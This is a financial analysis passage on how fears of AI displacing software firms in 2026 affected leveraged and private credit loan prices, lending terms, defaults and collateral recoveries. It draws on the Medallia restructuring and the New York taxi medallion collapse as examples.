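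## Loan prices, loan terms and access to credit

Many of the companies whose debts worried lenders in 2026 have few or no bonds and borrow instead through syndicated leveraged loans or from private credit funds. When the market price of such a loan falls, it can take years for the borrower's costs to rise, although the fall is often reported as if it raised them immediately.

### When repricing reaches the borrower

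Suppose a software company borrowed $400 million in 2021, all of it due in 2028. It pays 5 percentage points more than a base rate, a short-term market rate that follows the central bank's policy rate. With the base rate at 3.6%, the company pays 8.6% interest, or $34.4 million a year. Two years before the loan is due, investors start to doubt that the company will keep its customers, and the loan's price drops to 80 cents on the dollar. The company still pays $34.4 million a year, but anyone who buys the loan at that price will earn about 22% a year if the company repays in full.

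When an incumbent firm needs a new $400 million loan, lenders may want a margin of 8 percentage points instead of 5, which would add $12 million a year to its interest costs. They may instead keep the margin at 5 points but ask for stricter covenants, more collateral or a shorter term. They may also lend only $300 million, leaving the owners to find the other $100 million, or refuse to lend.

The traded price affects these decisions indirectly. A lender who can earn 22% by buying the company's existing loan has little reason to offer it a new one at 9%. But if investors will pay full face value for a loan, the company can usually replace it with a lower-interest one. ION Analytics describes one of the largest waves of such replacements on record in January 2026, when spreads were close to their all-time lows. Then the sell-off in software began. According to MetLife's *Leveraged Finance Asset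 Allocation Insights*, the share of US leveraged loans trading at or above face value fell from 67% in mid-January to 30% by February 22. By the end of March it was 14%, according to PitchBook, and most borrowers could no longer cut their interest this way.

### What private lenders charged up to the end of 2025

Private credit funds had not yet begun to charge borrowers for AI risk by the end of 2025. Avalos and colleagues examined filings by business development companies (BDCs) from the start of 2015 to the end of 2025, covering 18,097 borrowers. By late 2025, software companies, other information technology companies and companies in other industries all paid broadly similar spreads. Spreads had been falling for all three groups, and fastest on new loans. The decline on new loans is more telling because lenders can price a new risk only into new loans.

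They also ran a regression on 152,116 observations of spreads, from 208 BDCs and 2,302 software and other IT borrowers. In simplified form:

spread = b × (1 for software, 0 for other IT) + quarter effect + BDC effect + loan-type effect + controls

The three effects work like those in Gandhi and colleagues' bond study. The controls are the loan's length and size, and whether the BDC still counts the loan's interest as income. The coefficient *b* is the extra spread a software company pays, and it showed no difference between software and other IT companies.

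The regression is weaker evidence than the comparison of spreads in late 2025. It averages over 11 years, and ChatGPT did not exist for almost eight of them. If BDCs had charged software companies an extra half-point in 2025 alone, and each year had the same number of observations, *b* would have been only about 0.05 points. The regression also compares software only with other IT companies and does not control for how much debt a borrower has.

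The software loans were performing well. Borrowers were behind on less than 1% of them, a smaller share than in the rest of the BDCs' portfolios. Write-downs and the use of payment-in-kind interest also showed no sign of trouble, and software loans did not fall due sooner than others.

Shareholders in the BDCs also seemed calm. Listed BDCs with a lot of software loans traded at about the same multiple of their dividends as those with few, even though software companies' own shares had gone from a premium over the wider IT sector at the end of 2021 to a discount at the end of 2025. Avalos and colleagues suggest that investors hold BDCs for their dividends and may overlook a slowly growing risk while the dividends continue. The comparison covers only 17 BDCs in each group, and the researchers sorted them by their software lending in 2020, so the groups may have differed less by 2025.

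Avalos and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the similar spreads. The first is that the spreads were correct, either because BDCs lent only to software companies as sound as their other borrowers or because the danger from AI is overstated. The second is that competition during a long boom may have loosened lending standards, leading lenders to underprice the risk. In that case, a shock is more likely to cause losses at many funds at once and an abrupt repricing.

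Loose lending standards seem the better explanation. Careful selection could explain why software companies paid the same as others, but not why spreads fell for everyone. MSCI's finding that software borrowers carry more debt than others also counts against careful selection. Competition has continued since then. In November 2026, PitchBook reported that, in the view of a managing director at the investment firm KKR, competition had eliminated the extra return lenders used to earn on loans to smaller mid-sized companies.

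Under either interpretation, lenders have a smaller margin to absorb unexpected losses. For example, if a loan's spread narrows from 6 percentage points to 5 while expected losses rise from 1 point to 1.4, the premium for bearing risk shrinks from 5 points to 3.6.

### What banks reported

Banks seemed more cautious than private credit funds. In its January round, the Federal Reserve's *Senior Loan Officer Opinion Survey on Bank Lending Practices* (2026) asked US banks how AI had affected their willingness to lend since the start of 2025. For companies in sectors that AI harms, 31 of 53 banks were less likely to approve a loan, and only one was more likely. Among the largest banks, 13 of 19 were less likely. For companies in sectors that benefit from AI, 12 of 54 banks were more likely to approve a loan and three were less likely. No bank reported a change in its willingness to lend to companies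 with little exposure to AI.

The same banks considered AI good for borrowers in every sector the survey listed:

| Sector | Banks that saw AI as beneficial | No impact | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure and hardware, including software development | 42 | 6 | 2 |
| Transport, logistics and commerce | 35 | 20 | 0 |
| Energy and utilities | 32 | 20 | 0 |
| Business and professional services, including finance | 32 | 11 | 11 |
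| Personal and community services | 22 | 29 | 3 |
| Manufacturing and construction | 19 | 35 | 0 |

The two sets of answers are compatible. The question about approvals covered only sectors that AI was already harming, so the answers do not show whether banks thought any such sector existed. The sector question grouped software developers with telecommunications companies and makers of computer hardware, so a bank that expected AI to benefit chipmakers and harm software vendors could still have answered "beneficial". Business and professional services was the only sector in which a sizable minority of banks saw harm.

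According to the Federal Reserve's summary of the January round, banks answered between December 10, 2025 and January 2, 2026. This was before the worst of the software sell-off, so their caution was not a reaction to it.

The banks' answers are also consistent with the evidence from BDCs. The survey asked about refusals, while Avalos and colleagues measured the price of loans lenders had agreed to make. A lender that turns away the companies most threatened by AI can charge the rest the same as before.

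The Federal Reserve did not repeat the AI questions in April or July. In the *April 2026 Senior Loan Officer Opinion Survey on Bank Lending Practices*, which covers the months of the sell-off, slightly more banks tightened standards for business loans than eased them. Banks also tightened covenants and collateral requirements and charged more for riskier loans. Most banks that tightened cited worsening problems in particular industries, which the summary does not name. Yet more banks narrowed their spreads than widened them, so a study of interest rates alone would have missed the tightening.

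The *July 2026 Senior Loan Officer Opinion Survey on Bank Lending Practices* showed that standards had stopped tightening and spreads had narrowed further. Banks described their standards for most business loans as easier than the midpoint of the range since 2005, although standards for syndicated loans to low-rated companies were near the midpoint. Xinhua reported that in the autumn round, banks left standards for larger companies basically unchanged and demand for loans weakened, partly because companies had found better offers elsewhere. Small companies, however, faced tighter standards, according to PYMNTS's *Fed* (2026).

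So companies in general had no trouble borrowing in 2026. But because these surveys combine all industries, they could easily miss a shortage of credit in a single industry.

### Syndicated software loans in 2026

The trouble in software is much clearer in loans that trade. US software loans lost 2.97% in January and 4.17% in February, including interest, according to PitchBook. Over the two months they lost 7.02%, while US leveraged loans as a whole lost 1.08%. Software makes up 12% of the leveraged loan index, so it accounts for about 0.84 percentage points of the overall loss, and the rest of the index lost only about 0.3%.

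Some of the selling came from collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), funds that buy leveraged loans with money raised by issuing bonds. Creditflux's *Software loans face further declines as AI fears persist* (2026) describes CLO managers pushing prices down by selling software loans. Software loans recovered 1.3% in March, and prices improved further as concern about AI eased, but the recovery did not last.

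By late November, software loans yielded more than 13%, up from about 9% earlier in the year, according to EconoTimes' *Software Loan Yields Rise Above 13% as $65 Billion Maturity Wall Nears* (2026). The article names no source for the 13% figure and misleadingly describes it as software companies' cost of borrowing. A yield calculated from market prices is what a buyer of existing loans would earn if every borrower repaid on time, and a few loans trading at very low prices can raise the average.

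If the loan to the company in the earlier example traded at 72 cents on the dollar, it would yield about 29%. If a fifth of software loans were like that and the rest still yielded 9%, the average would be 13%. A fifth is realistic, since EconoTimes puts distressed software loans, those priced below 80 cents, at $40.5 billion in March, or roughly a fifth of all software loans in the index. A healthy software company might therefore still borrow at something like 9%, while a company whose loan trades at 72 cents would probably find no lender at any rate it could afford.

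New lending in 2026 shows the same split. Octus' *H1'26 LevFin Primary Experiences Highs and Lows* (2026) reports that loan offerings for the software companies Conga and Qualtrics stalled in the spring, and attributes this to the war with Iran as well as AI. But lenders financed the buyout of the video-game company Electronic Arts with a record $18 billion of debt. PitchBook's *Leveraged Loans* reports that borrowers moved a record $12 billion of debt from private credit funds to the syndicated market in the third quarter, though generally only the better borrowers could do so. In October, lenders to new buyouts were earning the least extra interest per unit of the borrower's debt since 2007.

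Software's falling share of new loans is harder to interpret, because lenders may have refused to lend, private equity firms may have bought fewer software companies, or the companies may have disliked the terms on offer. In private credit, that share has almost halved since 2022, by Vukelj's figures. EconoTimes reports that software once made up more than 30% of the leveraged loan index, over twice its present share. That peak looks too high for outstanding loans, since many buyout loans made in 2020 to 2022 run for seven years and would slow any fall in the share. The figure may describe new lending instead.

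Better evidence that lenders are refusing credit comes from people who arrange and follow these loans. In Morningstar's interview *PitchBook’s Lukatsky on Where Cracks Are Appearing in Private Credit*, the research head Lukatsky said that lenders were less willing to refinance companies rated B-minus, especially software companies. B-minus is just above the CCC ratings, which mark a serious risk of default. Thoma Bravo, a private equity firm that is a major owner of software companies, also expects trouble for software companies with debt coming due. Its view deserves some caution because it sees the shortage of credit as an opportunity for lenders with money to invest.

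EconoTimes reports that about $65 billion of software loans fall due in 2028 and 2029, including some $45 billion rated B-minus or lower. JPMorgan puts the software debt coming due at more than $100 billion, according to 李 in *美国严重不良贷款规模已升至2020年以来最高水平*. The two figures need not conflict, because JPMorgan's is not limited to those two years.

A company that can't refinance may ask its existing lenders to "amend and extend" its loan, which usually means giving it more time in return for a fee or a higher margin. If the lenders in the example moved the due date from 2028 to 2030 and raised the margin by 1.5 points, the company would pay another $6 million a year. Octus reports that companies with stalled offerings had to use such deals instead. The extra time lets a sound business increase its earnings relative to its debt, but a business that is losing customers will find it even harder to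 refinance when the new due date arrives.

### Many distressed loans, few missed payments

Distressed loans in the US market nearly doubled within a year. At the end of October 2025 they totaled $71.8 billion, or 5.09% of the market, according to Bloomberg's *DISTRESS WATCH* (2025), which attributed most of the recent rise to chemical companies. JPMorgan counted $139.8 billion in early October 2026, only about $4 billion below the peak of May 2020. Later that month, *$131 billion in distressed loans puts the squeeze on software companies* (Mark, 2026) gave a slightly lower total. JPMorgan includes loans priced at exactly 80 cents on the dollar and may cover a different set of loans, so the gap does not show that distress eased in October. PitchBook's own analysis, published on October 28, put distress at a six-year high.

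Software's share of the total depends on how broadly software is defined. JPMorgan attributes $54.4 billion, or 39%, to technology companies. PitchBook's *Distressed & Defaults* puts software alone at roughly a third, which would be about $44 billion of Mark's total. Most of the increase in software came early. Crowdfund Insider's *Distressed Credit Market Continues to Reflect Pressures from Leveraged Loans, High-Yield Bonds* (2026) reports a record $25 billion at the start of the year, and that figure had already passed $40 billion in March.

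Few of these companies have stopped paying. In the leveraged loan index, the payment default rate fell from 1.29% in January to 0.55% in October. Other published default rates are many times higher, mostly because they cover different borrowers or count more events as defaults:

| Default rate | Period | Rate | Borrowers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leveraged loan index, payment defaults | October 2026 | 0.55% | Companies with US syndicated loans |
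| Proskauer, private credit | Second quarter of 2026 | 2.5% | 716 senior loans worth $195.6 billion when made |
| Fitch, private credit | To the second quarter of 2026 | 6% | Private credit borrowers |
| Fitch, privately monitored ratings | 2025 | 9.2% | Companies that Fitch rates privately, many of them small |

*Private credit defaults hit 5-year highs even as fundraising surges* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports a record default rate of 6%. *Private credit defaults surge to new high, Fitch reports* (GlobeSt, 2026) gives a rate of 9.2%, for which Fitch counted debt restructurings as well as bankruptcies. Fitch's rate was 15.8% for companies with EBITDA of $25 million or less, but below 4% for those with more than $100 million. A fund that lends to small companies can therefore report far more defaults than one that lends to large companies, even if AI affects both equally.

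Restructuring explains much of the gap between distress and missed payments. In a distressed exchange, lenders accept worse terms, such as later repayment, so that the company can avoid an outright default. Morningstar's *Private credit defaults accelerating, led by distressed exchanges* (2026) reports that these exchanges accounted for 94% of the rating agency Morningstar DBRS's private credit downgrades to default in the year to February 2026, though there were only 17 such downgrades. David Hamilton of Moody's Analytics concluded that lenders had deferred the stress rather than resolved it, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Rise in distressed restructurings may have ‘deferred’ private credit stress* (2026).

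Default forecasts also depend on whether distressed exchanges count as defaults. JPMorgan expects a leveraged loan default rate of 4.5% for 2026. In The DESK's *Defaults creep higher in leveraged credit markets* (2026), Morgan Stanley predicts 5.5% for leveraged loans and 8% for private credit, with software leading the rise. Payment defaults were at 0.55% in October, so these rates would be plausible for 2026 only if they included distressed exchanges.

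The low payment default rate is some comfort to lenders because it shows that most software borrowers can still pay their interest. But a loan price below 80 cents on the dollar mainly reflects doubt about whether the borrower can repay the principal in 2028, and the default rate is little evidence of that.

### How much interest rates contributed

Higher interest rates have hurt these borrowers too, and sooner than AI did. In 2021, when the base rate was close to zero, the company in the example paid about 5%, or $20 million a year. It now pays $34.4 million. If lenders' fear of AI raised the margin to 8 points, the company would pay another $12 million a year, but only once it refinanced in 2028.

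The early sell-off nevertheless looks like a response to AI. Other leveraged loans barely fell in January and February, although their borrowers pay the same base rate. European software loans also lost 7.02%, even though a different central bank sets interest rates there. Morningstar Indexes (2026) notes that war in the Middle East also unsettled the loan market in those months, but a war would probably not hurt software companies more than airlines or chemical plants.

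Interest rates probably mattered more in the autumn. At the end of July the Federal Reserve kept its policy rate between 3.5% and 3.75% and was considering whether it would have to raise it (Derby, 2026, *Fed lending officer survey finds stable standard*). By October, according to JPMorgan, rising bond yields and the Federal Reserve's tougher stance were making it more expensive for heavily indebted companies to service and refinance their debts. Selling spread beyond software that month, and loans rated CCC lost 2.87%, their worst result since February.

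The yields EconoTimes reports suggest that roughly half of the increase in software loan yields was common to the whole leveraged loan market and half was particular to software. Software loans yielded about one percentage point more than leveraged loans in general in January, and the gap later grew to more than three points. If software yields rose from 9% to 13%, yields in general rose from about 8% to about 10%.

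Software companies have more debt than most borrowers, so rising interest rates hurt them more, and some of their extra yield may reflect rates rather than AI. MetLife reports that investors' worries about AI spread to insurance brokers and logistics companies, so AI may account for part of the market-wide rise in yields. *The Distress in Software Is About To Get Worse*, from the large private credit manager Apollo, attributes software's problems to both AI and high rates.

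If interest rates fell by two points, the company in the example would immediately save $8 million a year, but it would not regain customers who had left for AI tools. Lenders who feared such losses would still hesitate to refinance the loan.

### Why private valuations move late

Traded software loans fell in price within weeks of the AI announcements of early 2026, while private loans to similar companies took longer to fall. PitchBook's *July 2026 US Private Credit Monitor* (2026) reported that software loans held by the largest listed business development companies (BDCs) were losing value faster than the rest of their portfolios. PitchBook also found that, by late September, nearly 10% of the largest BDCs' investments were tied to borrowers in distress. Software loans and second-lien loans, which are repaid only after first-ranking loans, made up 89% of the increase over the year.

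Part of the delay comes from managers' own estimates, which usually start from a borrower's past results. Those results can look healthy long after customers with multi-year contracts have decided to leave.

Payment-in-kind interest then delays the missed payment that would force a markdown. Suppose the company in the example can no longer afford its $34.4 million of annual interest, and its lenders let it pay half in cash and add the other half to the debt. The company has not missed a payment, but it owes $417 million after one year and $435 million after two. If the business stays worth $480 million, the loan-to-value ratio rises from 83% to 91%. A BDC would normally report the unpaid half as income, although it has received no cash.

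Similarly, if lenders amend a covenant to loosen it before the company breaches it, the breach never appears in the statistics. Many such amendments are sensible, because a company with a temporary problem may be worth more if its lenders wait, and they can charge for waiting. Waiting is far riskier when the company is permanently losing customers to AI. If the $480 million business loses 15% of its value each year, it will be worth only $347 million after two years. By then its lenders, who could have been repaid in full at the start, would be owed $435 million.

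Some evidence suggests that private software loans are sounder than traded ones and that their valuations are not just slow to adjust. In the second quarter of 2026, the default rate in the Proskauer index fell to 2.5%, and software was stable. But a default index can lag just as valuations can. The largest BDCs reported a rising share of loans on which they had stopped counting interest as income, which is harder to dismiss. A *Wall Street Journal* analysis described by InvestmentNews found the highest default levels since at least 2021 at funds of Ares, Blackstone, Blue Owl and Golub.

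### How delay can turn into sudden repricing

When a fund is slow to mark down its loans, its investors have a reason to leave early. For example, a fund with no debt might value its loans at $1 billion when they would sell for only $900 million. If investors withdraw 5% of the fund at its stated value in each of four quarters, they take out about $185 million without sharing in the loss. Those who stay own loans worth about 88 cents for each dollar of stated value, instead of 90. The more investors suspect that a valuation is too high, the more reason they have to withdraw before others do.

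The fund also has to find the $185 million. Avalos and colleagues cite a result by Fang, Goldstein and Zeng (2026), in *The fragility of semi-liquid private credit funds*, that a fund's cash and the repayments it receives are usually not enough to cover repeated quarterly withdrawals of 5%. A 5% cap slows withdrawals, but a fund that runs short would still have to borrow from a bank or sell loans to pay them.

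Managers can also face pressure to exceed the cap, because refusing withdrawals damages their reputation. In early 2026 a large BDC paid out more than its cap for the first time. Other managers have kept to their caps. Private Equity Wire puts first-quarter withdrawals from private credit at around $13 billion and reports that BlackRock limited them at one of its main funds for two quarters in a row. Limits protect investors who stay, but they may alarm investors in similar funds.

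A forced sale can affect many funds because they lend to the same companies. About 60% of BDCs' software lending goes to borrowers that owe money to seven or more BDCs, up from less than 10% in 2015. If one BDC sells its share of a loan at 80 cents on the dollar, the others will find it hard to justify a value of 98 cents to their auditors. They then have to report losses in the same quarter, even though the borrower's business has not changed. The five largest BDCs hold about 37% of all software loans, so much of the loss would fall on a few managers.

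Most BDC lending is less fragile than this. Around three-quarters of the software loans belong to listed BDCs, whose investors can sell their shares but cannot withdraw money. Federal law limits how much BDCs can borrow, and most of their loans are senior and secured. A sudden fall in reported values therefore seems more likely than widespread forced sales. The risk is harder to judge in the private credit funds that do not disclose their loans. Avalos and colleagues point to stress tests by Chernenko and Scharfstein (2025), in which a severe downturn could force large asset sales across the sector.

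Banks are exposed mainly through their loans to these funds. In the April survey, banks reported that they had tightened their standards over the past year for every type of non-bank lender, as well as for private equity funds. They asked for stricter covenants and more collateral and offered smaller credit lines. Demand for such loans rose at the same time, mostly because the funds needed more cash. In July, banks still described these standards as tight compared with the years since 2011. Tighter standards protect banks, but a fund that cannot draw on a credit line has to sell loans sooner or make fewer new ones.

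Even software companies with good prospects could then lose access to credit because their lenders need cash. So far, there is little sign of a general credit shortage. By the end of July 2026, private credit funds were on course to raise more money than in all of 2025, according to InvestmentNews. Funds of $5 billion or more raised 57% of the money in the first half of the year, by PitchBook's count. A software company that needs to refinance in 2028 may therefore depend on a fairly small number of large lenders.

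## Collateral values and recoveries

If a software company cannot refinance when its loan falls due, its lenders have to recover their money from the business. They can sell it, take it over or run it for cash. Their recovery depends on how much the company is still worth once customers have begun to leave.

### What secures a software loan

Senior lenders to a software company usually hold a blanket lien, a claim on substantially everything it owns, including its code, customer contracts, data and brand. These assets would fetch little if sold separately, because code needs programmers who understand it, customers stop paying if the service stops, and much of the data may belong to the customers. An outsider won't pay more for code than it would cost to write something similar, and AI is lowering that cost. The lenders therefore rely on the going-concern value, which is what the business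 is worth if it keeps running.

Most US corporate lending relies on the value of a company's earnings. Lian and Ma (2020), in *Anatomy of Corporate Borrowing Constraints*, sorted the debts of non-financial companies by what creditors would collect in a default. About 20% was asset-based lending, secured by assets such as buildings, machinery and inventory. The lender hires an appraiser to estimate what the asset would sell for and lends a fraction of that. The other 80% was cash flow-based lending, in which lenders look to the earnings of the whole business and often cap its debt at a multiple of EBITDA. Among large companies with hardly any physical assets, the median company still had cash flow-based debt worth 21% of its total assets.

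US bankruptcy law makes this possible. Under Chapter 11, creditors cannot seize assets and disrupt the business, and what they receive depends on the value of the restructured company. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, cash flow lenders tend to get very little. Lian and Ma note that small companies are more likely to be liquidated.

A recurring-revenue loan comes with the same blanket lien but depends on earnings that do not exist yet. If a company's covenants switch to a debt ceiling of seven times EBITDA when its EBITDA is $20 million, it can have at most $140 million of debt. A company with $200 million would be in breach even if it had not lost any customers. According to White & Case's *What the future holds for ARR lending after the SaaS-pocalypse*, such loans typically switch after three to five years, and several of the larger ones are due to do so within a year. Lenders charged extra for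 this risk, a premium KBRA DLD puts at 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points.

Lian and Ma conclude that cash flow-based lending makes companies less vulnerable to falling asset prices, since a property slump does not reduce what they can borrow against earnings. This gives lenders little protection against displacement, because displacement reduces earnings. Among large companies with earnings covenants, an extra dollar of EBITDA was associated with about 28 cents of extra net borrowing, and a lost dollar may well reduce borrowing.

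### From a 27.5% loan-to-value ratio to 92%

Suppose a private equity firm pays $2 billion, or 20 times EBITDA, for a software company with EBITDA of $100 million, and borrows $550 million of the price. The debt is 5.5 times EBITDA, close to the PitchBook average of 5.6 times that Closelook's *The Software-Credit Nexus* (2026) quotes for software buyouts financed with syndicated loans since 2023. Some buyouts give lenders a much thinner equity cushion. Struta reports that debt covered nearly half of Thoma Bravo's $12.7 billion purchase of the software company Dayforce.

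| Situation | EBITDA ($m) | Multiple | Enterprise value ($m) | Loan-to-value ratio | Most that lenders can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At purchase | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 27.5% | 100% |
| EBITDA falls | 75 | 20 | 1,500 | 37% | 100% |
| Multiple falls | 100 | 8 | 800 | 69% | 100% |
| Both fall | 75 | 8 | 600 | 92% | 100% |
| Both fall, and buyers pay less | 75 | 6 | 450 | 122% | 82% |

Most of the loss in value comes from the lower multiple, which an EBITDA covenant does not measure. The ratio of debt to EBITDA rises only from 5.5 to 7.3. At 9% interest, EBITDA still covers the company's $49.5 million annual interest bill one and a half times. The company could still be paying on time when the lenders' cushion is almost gone.

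The 82% recovery rate also leaves out restructuring costs. If advisers' fees and lost customers reduce the value by a tenth, lenders recover 74%. Payment-in-kind interest lowers the recovery rate too, because it adds to the debt. If it had increased the company's debt by 4% a year for four years, the company would owe $643 million, and a $450 million sale would cover only 70% of that before restructuring costs.

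Lower recoveries also raise the credit spread, even if default is no more likely. With a 3% yearly chance of default, a fall in the expected recovery rate from 82% to 40% adds 1.26 percentage points to the spread, or $6.9 million a year on a new $550 million loan.

### Who would buy a displaced software company

Buyers may offer six times EBITDA instead of eight for reasons unrelated to the company being sold. Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity*, argued that collateral sells for least when its natural buyers are also in trouble. The best user of a specialized asset is usually another company in the same industry, and the shock that hurt the owner has often left that company short of cash and credit too. The asset then goes to an outsider, who pays less because it cannot run the asset as profitably. In the example, the business might be worth $600 million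 to a healthy competitor, but if no competitor can raise the money, the best offer may be $450 million from an outsider. Shleifer and Vishny treat this risk as a cost of borrowing and use it to explain why companies in some industries can carry more debt than those in others.

Medallia, which makes software for collecting customer feedback, was in this position in 2026, when its lenders were preparing to take it over. Its closest competitor, Qualtrics, would have been a natural buyer. But Vukelj reports that Qualtrics' own loan fell from 100 cents on the dollar in February to the mid-80s in May, and investors were reluctant to lend it more.

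Private equity firms that might buy a troubled software company often own others with the same problems. AI developers can raise money, but they have little reason to buy a company if they expect to win its customers anyway. Selling part of a company is no easier if buyers doubt its prospects. ION Analytics calculates that Solera, which sells software to insurers and vehicle fleets, would have to sell its fleet division for more than nine times EBITDA to reduce its debt adequately, well above a realistic price.

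Studies of past defaults only partly support Shleifer and Vishny. *Does industry-wide distress affect defaulted firms?* found that creditors recovered less when the industry was in distress and its surviving companies were short of cash, especially if the assets had little use in other industries. *Bankruptcy Fire Sales* found higher recoveries in industries with less capacity to borrow, the opposite of what the theory predicts. It also found that creditors recovered more than twice as much from companies that reorganized as from companies sold in bankruptcy, after adjusting for initial value and operating profits. Most of the sales attracted only one bidder. Companies that sold quickly may have been losing value faster, which those adjustments could miss. Even so, lenders have good reason to consider taking over a company before deciding to auction it.

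Waiting to sell collateral helps lenders only if the price is low because there are too few buyers. If it is low because the borrower's customers are leaving, later offers will probably be worse.

### Running the company for cash

An article on Mondaq argues that investors worry too much about how much a displaced company would sell for. A lender only needs the borrower to survive until the loan is repaid, and borrowers typically repay or refinance within three to four years. Customers leave gradually, which gives managers time to cut costs and use all spare cash to repay the debt. Javed, Plastino and Xu (2026), in *The Perfect Storm*, also expect struggling software companies to consider reducing investment, among other options.

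The plan can be tested on the company in the example. Suppose that after its decline it has revenue of $225 million and costs of $150 million. New managers halve the costs by ending product development and most selling, which doubles EBITDA to $150 million. All of it goes to the lenders, who charge 9% on the $550 million. Ignoring taxes and severance pay, the outcome depends on how fast the cash then shrinks:

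| Yearly fall in cash | Debt left after five years ($m) | When the debt is repaid |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98 | Seventh year |
| 15% | 162 | Ninth year |
| 30% | 319 | Never |

The lenders eventually get everything back if the cash shrinks by less than about 18% a year. Without the cost cuts, the limit would be less than 5%.

Even 18% is less generous than it looks, because some costs stay the same when customers leave. If revenue drops by 15% and costs remain at $75 million, cash drops by 22.5%. The remaining customers also have a reason to leave if the company stops improving its product. The plan could work for accounting systems that customers find hard to replace, but it is much riskier for simple tools. Armen Panossian of the investment firm Oaktree warned that some software companies' results could deteriorate quickly, according to Advisor Perspectives.

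The three-to-four-year figure also depends on someone else refinancing the loan. Mondaq's article suggests that a worried manager could stop lending to software companies and wait for existing loans to be repaid. One manager can do that, but if most did it at once, few borrowers could refinance, and lenders would have to wait for the cash shown in the table.

### New York's taxi medallions

Taxi medallions are a useful historical test because ride-hailing apps destroyed much of their value while lenders held them as collateral. A medallion is a city permit to pick up passengers who hail a cab in the street. New York had only about 13,600, and owners could sell them.

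New York taxi medallion prices kept rising for at least two years after Uber arrived in May 2011. Bagchi's *A Tale of Two Cities* shows that owner-driver medallions peaked at about $1 million and fleet medallions at $1.2 million. By the end of 2016, both had lost almost half their value. In June 2018, a medallion was worth $181,000, according to CU Times' *NCUA Closes 2nd Credit Union With Taxi Medallion Loans* (2018). In Chicago, the average medallion price fell from $357,000 in 2013 to $60,000 in 2016.

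Chicago's taxi medallion prices seemed to hold up at first because few medallions were sold. Sales fell from 507 in 2012 to 89 in 2014 and 12 in 2015. The median price was $194,000 in the last quarter of 2015 and $50,000 in the following quarter. A lender who valued its collateral at the latest sale price would have noticed most of the loss too late to act. Private credit managers who value software companies based on recent sales of comparable companies could make the same mistake.

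Bagchi compared New York medallion prices with taxi revenue, drivers' wages, interest rates and the number of Google searches for "Uber", a rough measure of its popularity. The growth in searches between 2013 and 2016 was associated with a fall of about $275,000 for an owner-driver's medallion and $400,000 for a fleet's, well over half of the total decline in each case. For Chicago, the estimate was larger than the whole decline. These estimates could be too high because Bagchi had no comparison city without Uber, so anything else that steadily hurt taxis in those years could look like an effect of Uber. New York, for example, launched a new class of cabs for its outer boroughs during the same period.

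Lenders had also helped push prices up. Rosenthal's investigation for the *New York Times*, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Brian M. Rosenthal of The New York Times* (2020), found that the price of a medallion rose from $200,000 in 2002 to more than $1 million in 2014, while drivers' incomes barely changed. By 2013 many buyers were making no down payment, and hundreds of drivers had signed loans whose payments never reduced what they owed. A former finance chief at one lender said it had stopped checking borrowers' incomes. Some fleet owners overpaid for medallions to raise the value of those they already had. Lenders replied that regulators had approved their practices and that nobody could have predicted Uber and Lyft.

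Three credit unions, which are lenders owned by their members, failed in 2018 after basing loans on inflated taxi medallion prices, often without checking whether borrowers could repay. Medallion loans made up 93% of lending at LOMTO, 71% at Melrose and 40% at Bay Ridge. The failures cost the federal fund that insures credit unions an estimated $765.5 million, according to the *Material Loss Review* by the regulator's inspector general, NCUA OIG (summarized in Credit Union Watch's *Loss to NCUSIF Was $765.5 Million*, 2019).

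The regulator, the National Credit Union Administration, then had to sell the failed lenders' loans in a market with few natural buyers left. It approached 23 firms, and six bid and two made final offers, according to RegReport's *Hood says NCUA contacted 23 firms in effort to find a purchaser* (2020). Marblegate, a firm that buys distressed assets, reportedly paid $350 million for roughly 4,500 loans. Filson's *The Betrayal*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, puts the price at 31 cents per dollar of book value.

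Both reckless lending and ride-hailing seem to have mattered. The 2018 price was slightly below the 2002 price, so much of the fall may have reversed a boom that drivers' earnings never justified. But a low loan-to-value ratio would not have protected a lender who valued medallions at the boom price. IHS Markit's *The Uber effect* reported that the average medallion loan at Medallion Financial, a listed lender, was 36% of the medallion's value. A lender would have lent $360,000 against a $1 million medallion at that ratio. If the borrower had repaid none of the principal by June 2018, the medallion would have covered half of the debt. The 36% figure may be too low, since the same article says the company lent $480 million against 800 medallions, or $600,000 each.

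A lender who looked at drivers' earnings would have lent much less. One driver, Mohammed Hoque, bought a medallion for $1 million in 2014. His loans cost $5,000 a month, and the most he could earn as an owner was $6,400.

Software lenders have one advantage over taxi medallion lenders, because a software company can change its product and lenders who take it over can pay for the change.

### What lenders have recovered so far

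Medallia's debt is the largest recent test of collateral value in software lending. Thoma Bravo bought the company in 2021 for about $6.4 billion, and lenders supplied $1.8 billion, a loan-to-value ratio below 30%. Vukelj reports that the debt had grown to almost $3 billion by 2026 because Medallia had borrowed more for acquisitions and added about $500 million of unpaid interest to the debt.

According to Octus' *PIK, Nonaccrual, Swap*, lenders based the size of Medallia's original loan on its recurring revenue, and the company missed the targets that would have turned the loan into an ordinary cash-paying one. At the end of 2025, the lenders refused to let Medallia keep deferring interest. Its yearly debt payments rose to about $300 million, compared with annual earnings of $200 million.

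In mid-2025, Blackstone, the largest lender, valued its loan at 87 cents on the dollar, while funds managed by Monroe still valued theirs at 98.5. By the end of March 2026, Blackstone's main private credit fund had cut its valuation to 60 cents. At that price, the $2.8 billion of debt implies a business worth about $1.7 billion, or eight and a half times its annual earnings.

Blackstone, Apollo and FS KKR took control of the company in June, with its debt reduced and new capital added, according to Giovacco (2026), in *US Private Credit*. Thoma Bravo and its co-investors lost about $5 billion. The lenders' loss is not yet final, because they now own shares whose value depends on how the company performs. More than 90 funds and other investment vehicles had held the loans, so most of them lost little.

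It is hard to say how much of this was due to AI. Some lenders had started marking the loan down in 2024, well before the software sell-off. Thoma Bravo blamed poor execution. The company had also been bought near the top of the market, with debt that became more expensive as interest rates rose. AI may have mattered more at the end, when it made both a sale and new money from the owners less likely.

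Few software defaults have gone through the courts. S&P Global's *Application software leads private IT sector bankruptcy filings* (2026) counts 30 bankruptcies among private US information-technology companies in 2025, half of them application software makers. Most of the $2.46 billion of liabilities belonged to one company, the education software provider Anthology, which filed in September 2025 and had emerged by March 2026 under the name Blackboard.

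Rating agencies' figures therefore come mostly from other industries. Bloomberg Law's *Private Equity Leans on Weaker Credit Safeguards, Moody's Says* (2025) reports what senior lenders recovered between 2023 and mid-2025, with and without covenants that require regular financial tests. The table adds other estimates that Advisor Perspectives collected, and the loss each implies if 3% of borrowers default in a year.

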